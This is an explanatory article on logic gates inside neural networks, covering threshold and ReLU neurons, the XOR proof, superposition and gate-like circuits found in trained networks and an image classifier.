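# Logic gates inside trained neural networks, and whether they count as algorithms

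## How can an artificial neuron act as a logic gate?

An artificial neural network is a program built from many copies of a simple arithmetic unit, the artificial neuron. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on a single number. A logic gate is a part of a system that computes a simple Boolean function, a rule that takes inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 0 or 1. Engineers design the gates in a computer chip, but nobody designs gates into a modern neural network, which gets its weights from training on examples. Researchers have nonetheless reported small groups of connections in trained networks that behave like AND, OR and XOR gates. Judging whether such a group amounts to an algorithm, meaning a step-by-step procedure for computing a function, first requires knowing what one neuron can compute.

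### Neurons, layers and training

A neuron with two inputs, a and b, has a weight for each, w1 and w2, and computes the sum w1·a + w2·b. In the oldest design, the threshold unit, the neuron outputs 1 if this sum is at least a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Many authors prefer to add a constant, the bias, to the sum and compare the result with zero. A bias of −1.5 is equivalent to a threshold of 1.5.

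Many current networks replace the all-or-nothing threshold with the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron can therefore output values such as 0.3 or 7, which makes it harder to call the neuron a logic gate, since a gate outputs only 0 or 1.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, and each later layer takes the outputs of earlier ones. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Stacking layers adds power only because of the jump in the threshold or the bend in the ReLU. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) shows that without the jump or bend, substituting the first layer's sums into the second layer's sum gives a single weighted sum of the original inputs, which one layer could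 compute.

Training sets the weights, usually starting from small random values. The training program runs the network on an example, compares the output with the correct one, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error. It then changes every weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process. This method is called gradient descent. It can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though a better setting exists further away.

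### Gates from single neurons

A truth table lists what a Boolean function returns for every possible input. With two inputs there are only four rows:

| a | b | a AND b | a OR b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. NOT takes a single input and flips it, so NOT 0 is 1 and NOT 1 is 0.

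Two identities named after the logician Augustus De Morgan connect AND with OR:

- NOT (a AND b) = (NOT a) OR (NOT b)
- NOT (a OR b) = (NOT a) AND (NOT b)

The first of De Morgan's laws is that "they are not both on" means the same as "at least one is off". Anyone can confirm either law by filling in the four rows of a truth table. Together, the laws imply that swapping 0 and 1 in both the inputs and the output turns an AND gate into an OR gate.

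An AND gate and an OR gate can be the same threshold unit with only the threshold changed. With both weights set to 1, the weighted sum is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four rows of the truth table. A threshold of 2 gives AND because only the last row reaches it, and a threshold of 1 gives OR because the last three rows do. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) uses these settings. Hanada instead uses biases of −1.5 for AND and −0.5 for OR, which are equivalent to thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5. These thresholds lie halfway between the sums that must be separated, so a little noise in the inputs doesn't change the output. NOT needs a negative weight. With a weight of −1 and a threshold of −0.5, the unit outputs 1 when its input is 0 and 0 when its input is 1.

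AND, OR and NOT are enough to build every other Boolean function. Dehghani describes building an AND (with NOTs where needed) for each row of the truth table where the answer is 1, so that it outputs 1 only for that row, and then feeding all these ANDs into one OR. So for any Boolean function, there is a network of threshold units that computes it. This method can use more units than necessary, since the number of rows doubles with each added input, and it doesn't show how training might find such a network.

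### Why one threshold unit cannot compute XOR

Suppose that some choice of w1, w2 and θ made a single unit compute XOR. Each row of the truth table then imposes a condition:

- (1,0) must give 1, so w1 ≥ θ.
- (0,1) must give 1, so w2 ≥ θ.
- (0,0) must give 0, so 0 < θ.
- (1,1) must give 0, so w1 + w2 < θ.

Adding the first two conditions gives w1 + w2 ≥ 2θ. Because θ is positive, 2θ is larger than θ, so w1 + w2 > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no such unit exists.

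The four possible pairs of inputs to a two-input logic gate can be drawn as the corners of a square. A threshold unit divides the plane along a straight line and outputs 1 on one side and 0 on the other. One line can separate the corner (1,1) from the rest, which gives AND, or the corner (0,0) from the rest, which gives OR. XOR is not linearly separable, because it outputs 1 at two opposite corners and 0 at the other two, and no single straight line can separate those pairs.

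Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, found the four-inequality argument hard to extend to many inputs and gave a second one. They stated it for the complement of XOR ("a and b are equal"), but it works the same way for XOR. Swapping a and b doesn't change XOR, so if the weights w1 and w2 worked, the swapped weights would work too, and so would the average of w1 and w2, used for both inputs. The weighted sum would then depend only on how many inputs are 1. It would have to be below θ for zero 1s, at least θ for one, and below θ again for two. This is impossible because each additional 1 changes the sum by the same amount, so the sum can't rise and then fall.

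The parity function returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so XOR is parity for two inputs. Minsky and Papert studied devices that add up weighted votes, each based on a simple test of some of the inputs. They proved that such a device can compute parity only if at least one of the tests depends on every input.

### A two-neuron XOR network

Two stages of threshold units can compute XOR, which is "a OR b, and NOT both". Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, drew about the smallest network that does this. One hidden threshold unit, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, computes AND. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives a and b directly with weights of 1, and the hidden unit's output with a weight of −2. When both inputs are on, the hidden unit's contribution of −2 cancels their sum of 2, so the output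 stays off.

The same arithmetic works with ReLU neurons, and the resulting network is small enough to serve as a test case for everything that follows:

- h1 = ReLU(a + b)
- h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

| a | b | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is XOR. As the count a + b grows from 0 to 2, y rises to 1 and then falls back to 0. A single threshold unit's sum could not do this, but here the bend in h2 makes y reverse direction.

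On these four inputs, h2 matches AND exactly, and h1 counts the inputs that are on. The ReLU in h1 has no effect here, since a + b is never negative when the inputs are 0 or 1. Because h1 is positive exactly when a OR b is true, it can be labeled OR if any positive number counts as 1. But the output depends on h1's actual value, which at (1,1) is 2, while an OR gate would give 1. If h1 were a true OR gate, the output at (1,1) would be 1 − 2 = −1, and the network would fail. The weight on h2 would have to be −1 instead of −2.

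### One function, two algorithms

A Boolean function is only its truth table. There are usually many ways to work the table out, and those are algorithms. For XOR, two standard formulas are

1. (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
2. (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)

The first checks that something is on and then rules out the case where both are. The second looks for each of the two acceptable cases separately. De Morgan's laws turn one formula into the other: NOT (a AND b) becomes (NOT a) OR (NOT b), and multiplying out the brackets leaves the second formula plus two impossible terms, a AND NOT a and b AND NOT b, which drop out. So the formulas must agree on every input. They differ in the values they pass through on the way:

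| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | NOT a AND b | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network can implement the second formula with two hidden neurons as well. Let g1 = ReLU(a − b), g2 = ReLU(b − a) and y = g1 + g2. On inputs of 0 and 1, g1 is exactly a AND NOT b, g2 is NOT a AND b, and y is XOR. This network gives the same outputs as the one above on all four inputs, so testing those outputs cannot distinguish the two.

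The hidden activations can rule out the second formula. In the first network, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0 on both (0,1) and (1,0). The hidden layer therefore doesn't preserve which input was on, and no part of the network could represent a AND NOT b. This does not quite establish the first formula, because of the problem with h1. "Count the inputs that are on, and subtract 2 if both are" also describes the activations, without any rounding, so more than one algorithm may fit the same network.

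### From designed gates to trained ones

The idea that a neuron could act as a logic gate began as a theory of the brain. Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a largely self-taught logician, published it in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Their neuron either fires or does not. It fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active together, but a single active inhibitory input blocks it completely. Dehghani warns against confusing this complete block with the negative weights of later models, which are equivalent only when they are large enough to outweigh any possible excitation.

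McCulloch and Pitts drew small nets for OR, for AND and for "a AND NOT b". They then gave a method for building a net with a desired behaviour, which is to write the behaviour as a logical expression, build a net for the innermost bracket, and work outwards. They applied it to an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels warm. In their net, the neuron for the sensation of heat fires if the heat receptor was active one time step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago and silent two steps ago. Their method could not build a neuron that computes NOT alone, because no neuron in such a net can fire when every input is silent. Computing NOT requires an extra source that is always on.

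They also saw that indefinitely many differently wired nets can realise the same expression, so inference from a net's behaviour to its wiring "is not unique".

The 1943 theory did not explain how a network could learn its gates from experience. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, introduced in 1958, had weights that changed with training, and later work proved that a simple correction rule finds suitable weights whenever a single layer of them can perform the task. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) analyzed what such machines can and cannot compute, however they are trained. Researchers already knew that a hidden layer removes these limits. Rumelhart and colleagues credit Minsky and Papert with pointing out that, given enough hidden units, some setting of the weights produces any required mapping. The field still lacked a procedure for finding those weights.

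That procedure was back-propagation, which *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented. It passes the output error backwards through the connections, so that each hidden neuron gets its own correction. It needs neurons whose output changes smoothly, because a hard threshold has no useful slope, so Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1.

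Their first test, described in the longer 1985 report, was XOR. They trained networks on it hundreds of times, and only two runs got stuck. Both runs used networks with two hidden units and reached the same local minimum, where the output stayed at 0.5 for two of the four inputs despite further training.

One of the successful networks had the same layout as the hand-drawn one, with a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output. After 558 passes through the four input combinations, it had learned a different solution. The hidden unit had a positive bias and a weight of −6.4 from each input, so it was on only when both inputs were off. The output unit had a bias of 6.3, a weight of −4.2 from each input and a weight of −9.4 from the hidden unit. With one input on, the sum is 6.3 − 4.2 = 2.1, so the output is high. With both on, the sum is −2.1, so the output is low.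 With neither on, the hidden unit switches on and makes the output low.

Rumelhart and colleagues called this "a sort of mirror image" of their own design. The hidden unit computes NOT (a OR b), which by De Morgan's second law equals (NOT a) AND (NOT b). This is the hand-drawn AND gate with both inputs flipped, so the description is exact. Flipping both inputs leaves XOR unchanged, so both versions compute it correctly, and the training examples don't favour either one.

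Their parity networks also learned a simple scheme. In its basic form, the first hidden unit turns on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts their values, which for two inputs gives OR minus AND. In one four-input network, training again produced the reverse scheme, in which the hidden units counted the inputs that were off.

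McCulloch and Pitts chose a threshold that made a neuron compute AND. Rumelhart and colleagues instead specified the output they wanted for each input, and training produced five weights and two biases. They then had to work out what the hidden unit was doing. Their interpretation is easy to check by hand because there are only seven numbers and four possible inputs. But in a larger network, a neuron that looks like an AND gate may receive inputs other than 0 and 1, and other neurons may cancel its output before it has any effect.

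## What gates do small networks learn when trained on logical tasks?

Rumelhart and colleagues could name the gate in their XOR network because its single hidden unit computed only one function. In networks trained on longer logical formulas, neurons tend to take part in several computations at once, and each computation involves many neurons. A search for "the AND neuron" can therefore fail even in a network that computes every AND correctly.

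### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its internal activity. In an image model it might be "there is a wheel here", and in a logical task it might be "inputs 3 and 11 are both on". The obvious arrangement is one neuron per feature, but a network can also represent a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern of activity across several neurons. This lets the network represent more features than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated this in small ReLU networks and called it superposition.

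Two neurons whose activations can take any positive or negative value can hold three features, for example in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To check whether feature 1 is on, we can take a weighted sum of the activations, using feature 1's direction as the weights. A weighted sum of a layer's activations is called a readout. This one is 1 when only feature 1 is on and −0.5 when only feature 2 or only feature 3 is on. The −0.5 is interference, the effect of one feature on another's readout, and a ReLU placed after the sum removes it.

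Superposition fails when several features are on together. With features 1 and 2 both on, each readout drops to 0.5, and with all three on, the activations cancel to zero. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, meaning only a few are on at any one time.

The description so far covers only storage. A network computes in superposition when it computes more functions than it has neurons. A neuron that takes part in several unrelated functions is called polysemantic.

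### Networks trained on ORs of ANDs

*Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability* describes a way to find gates in such networks from the signs of their weights and biases alone. It relies on a theory called feature channel coding. A feature channel is a set of neurons with matching weights from all the inputs that a feature depends on. For example, the channel for the AND of inputs 3 and 11 might be six neurons, each with positive weights from both inputs and a negative bias. Each neuron then computes something like ReLU(x3 + x11 − 1), which is positive only when both inputs are on. Neuron h2 in the two-neuron XOR network computes the same function.

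The method's developers trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU neurons and one output to compute an OR of eight ANDs. They paired the inputs at random, with each pair forming one AND, so the correct answer was 1 if both inputs in any pair were on. They trained the network on 30,000 random examples, each with two to six inputs on.

The first-layer weights form a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. Almost no pattern is visible in the table's original order. When the team put the columns of paired inputs side by side, many entries matched, and the match became nearly perfect once they kept only the neurons with a positive weight to the output. Inputs 3 and 11 both have positive weights into neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Inputs 9 and 13 share neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14, and inputs 5 and 12 share neurons 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15. All the neurons with a positive output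 weight have clearly negative biases, as an AND gate requires.

These sets overlap. Neuron 4 belongs to four channels. It gives about the same output for inputs 3 and 11, which should make the answer 1, and for inputs 3 and 4, which should not, so it isn't an AND gate for any particular pair. The two cases differ in how many neurons are active. Inputs 3 and 11 share six neurons, while inputs 3 and 4 share only two, neurons 0 and 4.

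The signal from those two neurons still reaches the output, but neurons with a negative output weight offset it. Neuron 3 has positive weights from inputs 3 and 4 and a negative weight from input 11. When inputs 3 and 4 are on, their contributions add up, and neuron 3 lowers the output strongly. When inputs 3 and 11 are on, their contributions largely cancel, so neuron 3 has little effect. The team describes the negative neurons as essentially computing an XOR, since they respond when one input in a pair is on and the other is off. Strictly, each of these neurons computes only half of XOR, as g1 and g2 each did in the first section.

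Putting partners side by side requires knowing the formula in advance, so the team also tried to recover it from the first-layer weights alone. Their procedure takes the absolute value of every weight, then matches each input's column with the column that correlates with it most closely. Dropping the signs makes sense because partners have equal weights into the positive neurons but often opposite weights into the negative ones, so only the sizes match across all neurons. The team tested the procedure on a range of network sizes and training-set sizes, with ten random formulas for each combination. It almost always recovered the entire formula when the network had trained on enough examples to do well on new ones.

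There are 2,027,025 ways to pair up 16 inputs, so guessing can't explain this success. But the procedure finds only the pairs, not the gate that combines them. It assumes that inputs come in pairs, and it drops the signs, which are needed to tell an AND from other gates. A network that XORed each pair, using neurons like g1 and g2, would also have perfectly matching columns. The evidence that these networks compute ANDs comes from the signs and the biases.

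This network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs, so it could have used one neuron per AND and left the other eight idle, but its ANDs shared neurons anyway. The team hypothesizes that gradient descent is more likely to settle into an overlapping solution because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones. If so, polysemantic neurons are not always a sign that a network has too few neurons.

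The same kind of channel could also handle ANDs of ORs through De Morgan's laws. The formula (a OR b) AND (c OR d) is false exactly when a and b are both off or c and d are both off. A neuron computing ReLU(1 − a − b) outputs 1 only when a and b are both off. An output unit with a positive bias and strong negative weights from such neurons, one for each OR, is on unless one of the ORs is false. Each of these hidden neurons computes an AND of flipped inputs, the same mirrored gate that Rumelhart and colleagues found in their trained XOR network.

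The team then lengthened the formulas until the networks failed, raising the number of ANDs from 2 to 64. Each AND now took four inputs from a pool of 32, and the hidden layer had 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Half the training examples had all four inputs of some AND switched on, and the other half had only three of the four, so rough counting would not have been enough. Errors began to build up once there were about as many ANDs as hidden neurons.

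With short formulas, nearly all the neurons with a positive output weight had a negative bias. Past 15 to 20 ANDs, more and more of them had a positive bias, whatever the size of the hidden layer. In the networks with 32 or 64 neurons, this change began before errors appeared, so the networks still gave the right answers while a growing share of their neurons no longer fitted the description of a soft AND.

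The method also has a narrow range. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the framework as designed for two-layer networks, with one hidden layer and an output layer. They used it in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* to study whether removing knowledge from a trained network really erases it.

### The AND of every pair

A layer of ReLU neurons can compute more than about one AND per neuron, which was the limit in those experiments. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a problem that shows how much further sharing can go. Given m inputs, of which at most s are on at once, the task is to build a single layer of d ReLU neurons from which a readout can recover the AND of any pair. For 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs.

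Hänni and colleagues require each readout to be within a small error ε of the correct 0 or 1 on every allowed input. Under a weaker standard, the readout would only have to be higher whenever the AND is true than whenever it is false. They reject this standard because the gap between readouts for true and false ANDs can then be arbitrarily small, and a later layer may be unable to combine the results into further ANDs and ORs.

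The simple solution uses one neuron for each pair, computing ReLU(a + b − 1). The economical one works as follows:

1. Each neuron gets a weight of 1 from a small random subset of the inputs and a weight of 0 from all the others. Its bias is −1, so its output is positive when at least two inputs in its subset are on.
2. The readout for a given pair averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both members of the pair.
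3. If both inputs are on, each of those neurons outputs at least 1. If one or both are off, most of them output 0. The exceptions are neurons whose subsets happen to contain other active inputs.

The readout is never below the correct value, so it errs only toward false alarms. To keep false alarms small, Hänni and colleagues include each input in a subset with probability p = log²m/√d. Any pair then shares about dp² = log⁴m neurons. Only a fraction p of those neurons also receive any given third input, and p shrinks as d grows, so averaging dilutes the interference. For fixed s and ε, the number of neurons required grows only as a power of log m, while the one-neuron-per-pair solution grows as m². When the inputs arrive in superposition, Hänni and colleagues' theorem requires about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the paper's abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3).

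In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds for computing in superposition, which hold for any choice of weights. They also showed that a network can compute m′ features that are pairwise ANDs with on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons, whereas storing m′ features can take as few as log m′. For a million features, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants, storage takes about 20 neurons and computation about 20,000. Adler and Shavit count a network's parameters as well as its neurons, while Hänni and colleagues allow a separate set of readout weights for every pair, so their smaller neuron counts apply to a less restrictive version of the problem.

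### What training finds instead

A mathematician chose the weights in these constructions, so experiments are needed to show whether gradient descent finds anything similar. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) showed that one early example was misleading. It was a toy model that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, and they traced its advantage to mixing between the inputs along a route that bypasses the hidden layer. Removing that route and penalizing the fourth power of each error, which weights large errors much more heavily, produces a network that does share its neurons. Each function then uses five to seven of the 50 neurons, in overlapping sets that resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues.

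Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs AND problem itself and got a different solution. The standard setup had m = 100 inputs, d = 1,000 hidden neurons and exactly s = 3 inputs on in each example. A trained readout layer produced the AND of every pair. Only three of the 4,950 pairs have both inputs on in any example, so a network that always output 0 would be right for almost every pair. To counter this, Newgas weighted the errors so that pairs with zero, one and two inputs on had equal total weight as groups. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

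The weights into each hidden neuron settled close to two values, one positive and one negative, with no visible pattern in which inputs got which. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, so the average was close to zero. Few weights, if any, were negligible, and every hidden neuron contributed to every output. This remained true even when Newgas supplied one hidden neuron per pair, enough for each AND to have its own.

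The circuit needed sparse inputs. With ten or more of the 100 inputs on, and no more neurons than inputs, some networks learned, instead of AND, roughly 0.4 × (a + b), which gives 0.4 when one input is on and 0.8 when both are.

For any two inputs, v1 and v2, the hidden neurons fall into four classes according to their weights from those inputs. Class A neurons have the positive weight from both, and class C neurons have the negative weight from both. Class B1 neurons have the positive weight from v1 and the negative weight from v2, and class B2 neurons have the reverse. If a neuron's weight from each input is positive with probability 0.75, a layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 563 in class A, 188 each in B1 and B2, and 63 in class C. A neuron in class A for one pair of inputs may be in class C for another.

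Newgas works through the case with a bias of 0.05, ignoring all other inputs. On the row where v1 and v2 are both on, for instance, a class A neuron outputs 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.25. A B1 neuron gets 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The full table is:

| v1 | v2 | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
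| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the readout formulas, each letter stands for the average output of its class. The first formula gives AND, and Newgas found that the trained readout weights closely match it. On the first row, all four classes output the same value, so the two positive terms cancel the two negative ones. On each of the middle rows, class A and one of the B classes both output 0.15 and cancel. On the last row, only class A is active, so the result is 4 × 0.25 = 1.

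The second formula computes XOR from the same neurons, but does not use class A. On the first row, (20/3) × 0.1 and (40/3) × 0.05 both equal 2/3, so they cancel and the result is 0. On each middle row, a single B class outputs 0.15, so the result is (20/3) × 0.15 = 1. On the last row, B1, B2 and C all output 0, so the result is 0.

Changing only the readout weights gives any of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs. Only class A is active on the last row, (1,1), so that row fixes the weight on A. Row (1,0) then fixes the weight on B1, (0,1) the weight on B2, and (0,0) the weight on C. For OR, the readout is 4A + (8/3)(B1 + B2) − (28/3)C.

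The table leaves out the other active inputs, but their effect can be calculated from the same constants. In Newgas's standard setup, when v1 and v2 are both on, a third input is on too, adding 0.1 to about three quarters of the neurons and −0.25 to the rest. Averaged over large classes of neurons, the AND readout is then 1.05 on the last row and still 0 on the others, while the XOR readout is about 1.3 on the middle rows and 0 on the first and last. With only 1,000 neurons, the averages are imperfect, so when both inputs in a pair are off and three others are on, the readout varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.12 for AND and 0.31 for XOR. XOR is noisier mainly because it puts its largest weight on class C, which has only about 63 neurons.

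Newgas proposes two reasons why training prefers this dense circuit to the sparse construction. The first is that the dense circuit may be less noisy. Each of its neurons picks up more interference, but each readout can average over many more neurons. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error grows as s²/d in the dense circuit and as s/(√d · log²m) in the sparse one, which would favour the dense circuit when s is small compared with √d/log²m. The analysis omits constant factors and, as Newgas acknowledges, relies on unproven approximations. It is also largely inconclusive at the size of the main experiment, where s is 3 and √d/log²m is about 1.5 (using natural logarithms). At that size, the sparse construction would connect each input to a given neuron with probability 0.67, so it would hardly be sparse.

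Weight decay is the second, simpler reason. Its penalty grows more than proportionally with the size of a weight, so many small weights incur a smaller total penalty than a few large ones that compute the same thing. This favours spreading a computation over every available neuron.

In the same experiments, Newgas also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, whose weights followed a similar pattern. Compared with random weights, the two-valued weights reduced the error only by a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues had already proved that a wide enough layer with random weights and no biases has an accurate readout for the AND of every pair of inputs. The readout in their proof assigns a positive weight to neurons whose weights from the two inputs have the same sign, and a negative weight to those whose signs differ. In Newgas's terms, this is the pattern A +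 C − B1 − B2. As Newgas suggests, much of what looks like a learned set of gates may therefore come from random mixing of the inputs followed by a well-chosen weighted sum.

### Where the gate is

Unlike an AND gate on a chip, the AND of v1 and v2 in Newgas's network has no specific location among the hidden neurons. No single neuron computes it, and every neuron contributes equally to thousands of other ANDs, in one class or another. A search for neurons with the signs of a soft AND would fail because the biases in the worked example are positive. The readout can't compute AND alone, because AND is not a weighted sum of the inputs. The hidden layer provides the nonlinearity that AND requires, and the readout selects AND from the sixteen functions that the layer makes available.

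The two-neuron XOR network works the same way on a smaller scale. With the same hidden neurons, changing its output from h1 − 2·h2 to h1 − h2 turns XOR into OR, and using h2 alone gives AND. Its readouts can produce fewer functions than those of Newgas's network because its hidden layer doesn't preserve which input was on. With a constant added where necessary, they cover only the eight Boolean functions that treat a and b alike.

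"The network contains an XOR gate" can therefore mean either that the network computes XOR with its trained weights or that an added readout could compute XOR from its hidden layer. The two-neuron network has output weights that produce XOR, so it computes XOR in the first sense. Newgas's network computes the AND of every pair in the same sense, because it has trained readout weights for each one. It has no readout weights for XOR, but someone could add them, just as researchers can fit readouts for XORs to the activations of language models. If we counted every function that some readout could produce, the hidden layer would contain all sixteen gates for each of the 4,950 pairs, and a layer of random weights would contain much the same.

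The sharing also causes problems for methods that look for a circuit by cutting a network down to a few important connections. Newgas points out that these methods assume a sparse circuit exists. In the dense network, removing any one neuron slightly changes every output, and no small subset of neurons computes the AND of v1 and v2.

### Training that builds the gates in

Another approach is to give up on finding gates after training and to build networks whose gates are known from the start. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, present an algorithm called MACCHIATO that learns a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates first and turns it into a ReLU network afterwards. It starts from an incomplete truth table, meaning the correct answers for some of the possible inputs, and proceeds in stages:

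1. It estimates how much each input influences the errors that remain, by comparing examples that differ in that input alone.
2. It selects a small number of the most influential inputs and passes them to ESPRESSO, a standard program that finds compact formulas made of ANDs joined by ORs.
3. It combines the new formula with the existing circuit by XOR, then repeats the process on whatever errors are left.

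XOR is a natural way to make corrections, because XORing an answer with 1 flips it and XORing it with 0 leaves it unchanged. Suppose the first stage computes a OR b but the correct function is a XOR b. The only error is at (1,1), so the correction is a AND b, which is 1 only for that input. The combined circuit, (a OR b) XOR (a AND b), is correct for all four inputs.

Once the circuit is complete, a second procedure replaces each gate with a small ReLU network that computes it exactly. The resulting network comes with what Ghoukasian and Kratsios call a certificate, a record of which part of the network computes which gate. They do not claim that every neuron has its own meaning. That caution is sensible, because the two-neuron XOR network as a whole computes XOR exactly on inputs of 0 and 1, even though h1 is not an exact gate.

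Under fairly strict conditions, the method also guarantees that the expected share of wrong answers in the full truth table falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. For a task with B inputs, the errors left at each stage must depend on at most log₂B inputs (six out of 64, for example), and the algorithm must be able to identify those inputs.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios tested their networks on artificial tasks where only a few inputs matter, comparing them with ordinary networks of the same depth and width trained with Adam, a common form of gradient descent. Their networks did better in several settings where data was scarce or the task suited the method's stage-by-stage approach, while the ordinary networks did better in others. Working in stages also made the logic search more practical, as the algorithm finished on problems where running ESPRESSO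 on all the inputs at once exceeded a three-hour limit.

Gradient descent plays no part in choosing these gates, so the results don't show what it learns on its own. The compiled networks are useful for interpretability research in a different way, because researchers can first test a method for finding gates on a network whose gates are already known. This is an easy test, though, because a compiled network keeps its gates in separate blocks, while the networks trained by gradient descent on ORs of ANDs and on the all-pairs problem spread their gates over shared neurons.

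## What gate-like circuits have been reported in image and language models?

Since 2020, researchers have described gate-like circuits in several image and language models. These models receive pixels or words, whereas the networks trained on ORs of ANDs received inputs of 0 or 1. Before researchers can claim that part of an image or language model computes AND, they have to find internal signals that stand for something like "wheel" or "Texas" and decide how strong each signal must be to count as on. Some of the descriptions come from reading the weights, others from recording activations, and the rest from interventions, which are experiments where researchers change an internal signal and record what happens to the output.

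### Dog heads and cars in an image classifier

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported in *Zoom In* that some circuits in InceptionV1, a network that names the contents of photographs, implement AND, OR or XOR over visual features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the "Circuits" research programme to this essay.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning it applies each neuron at every position in the image. The weights between two neurons form a small grid, for example 5 by 5, so they specify both which earlier feature matters and where it should appear.

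The dog-head circuit spans four layers. One group of neurons responds to heads facing left, and a mirror-image group to heads facing right. Over three layers, each group inhibits the other through negative weights. The last neurons in the circuit have positive weights from both groups, so they respond to a head facing either way. This is an OR whose inputs are "left-facing head" and "right-facing head". Olah and colleagues call the pattern "unioning over cases" and say the mutual inhibition gives the circuit "some XOR like properties".

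A simplified version shows how both descriptions can apply. Let a and b be the strengths of the left and right signals, and suppose each pathway subtracts k times the other:

y = ReLU(a − k·b) + ReLU(b − k·a)

With only one signal on, y is 1 whatever the value of k. With both on, y is 2 if k = 0, 1 if k = 0.5 and 0 if k = 1. So k = 0.5 gives an exact OR, while k = 1 gives the second XOR network from the first section. The two gates differ only when both signals are on, which never happens with a photograph of one dog. Olah and colleagues do not report the circuit's response when both signals are on at the same position.

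Their evidence for the circuit comes from its weights, images optimized to excite each neuron, and photographs that strongly excite it. They planned to test their account by editing the weights, but left that for a later article. They also mention more direct connections from eye, fur and snout detectors to the final head detectors, so the final neurons depend on more than the two signals in the claimed OR.

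The AND-like example is a neuron that detects cars. It takes input from wheel and window detectors in the previous layer and responds to wheels in the lower part of its grid and windows in the upper part. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This is an example of superposition of two features, cars and dogs, that rarely appear together.

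### How a weighted sum can pass for AND

The wheel and window detectors are ReLU neurons, so their outputs can vary in strength. A neuron that adds these outputs can match AND on most photographs but fail on unusual ones. For example, a hypothetical car detector might compute ReLU(a + b − 0.8), where a is the wheel signal and b is the window signal. A clearly visible part might usually produce a signal of 0.5, and occasionally 1 or 1.5.

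| Wheels (a) | Windows (b) | a + b − 0.8 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first four rows are the truth table of AND, if any positive output counts as 1. In the fifth row, a strong wheel signal without any windows, as a pile of tyres might produce, gives the same output as an ordinary car. A later neuron that receives only this output can't distinguish the two. In the sixth row, an even stronger wheel signal gives more than three times that output.

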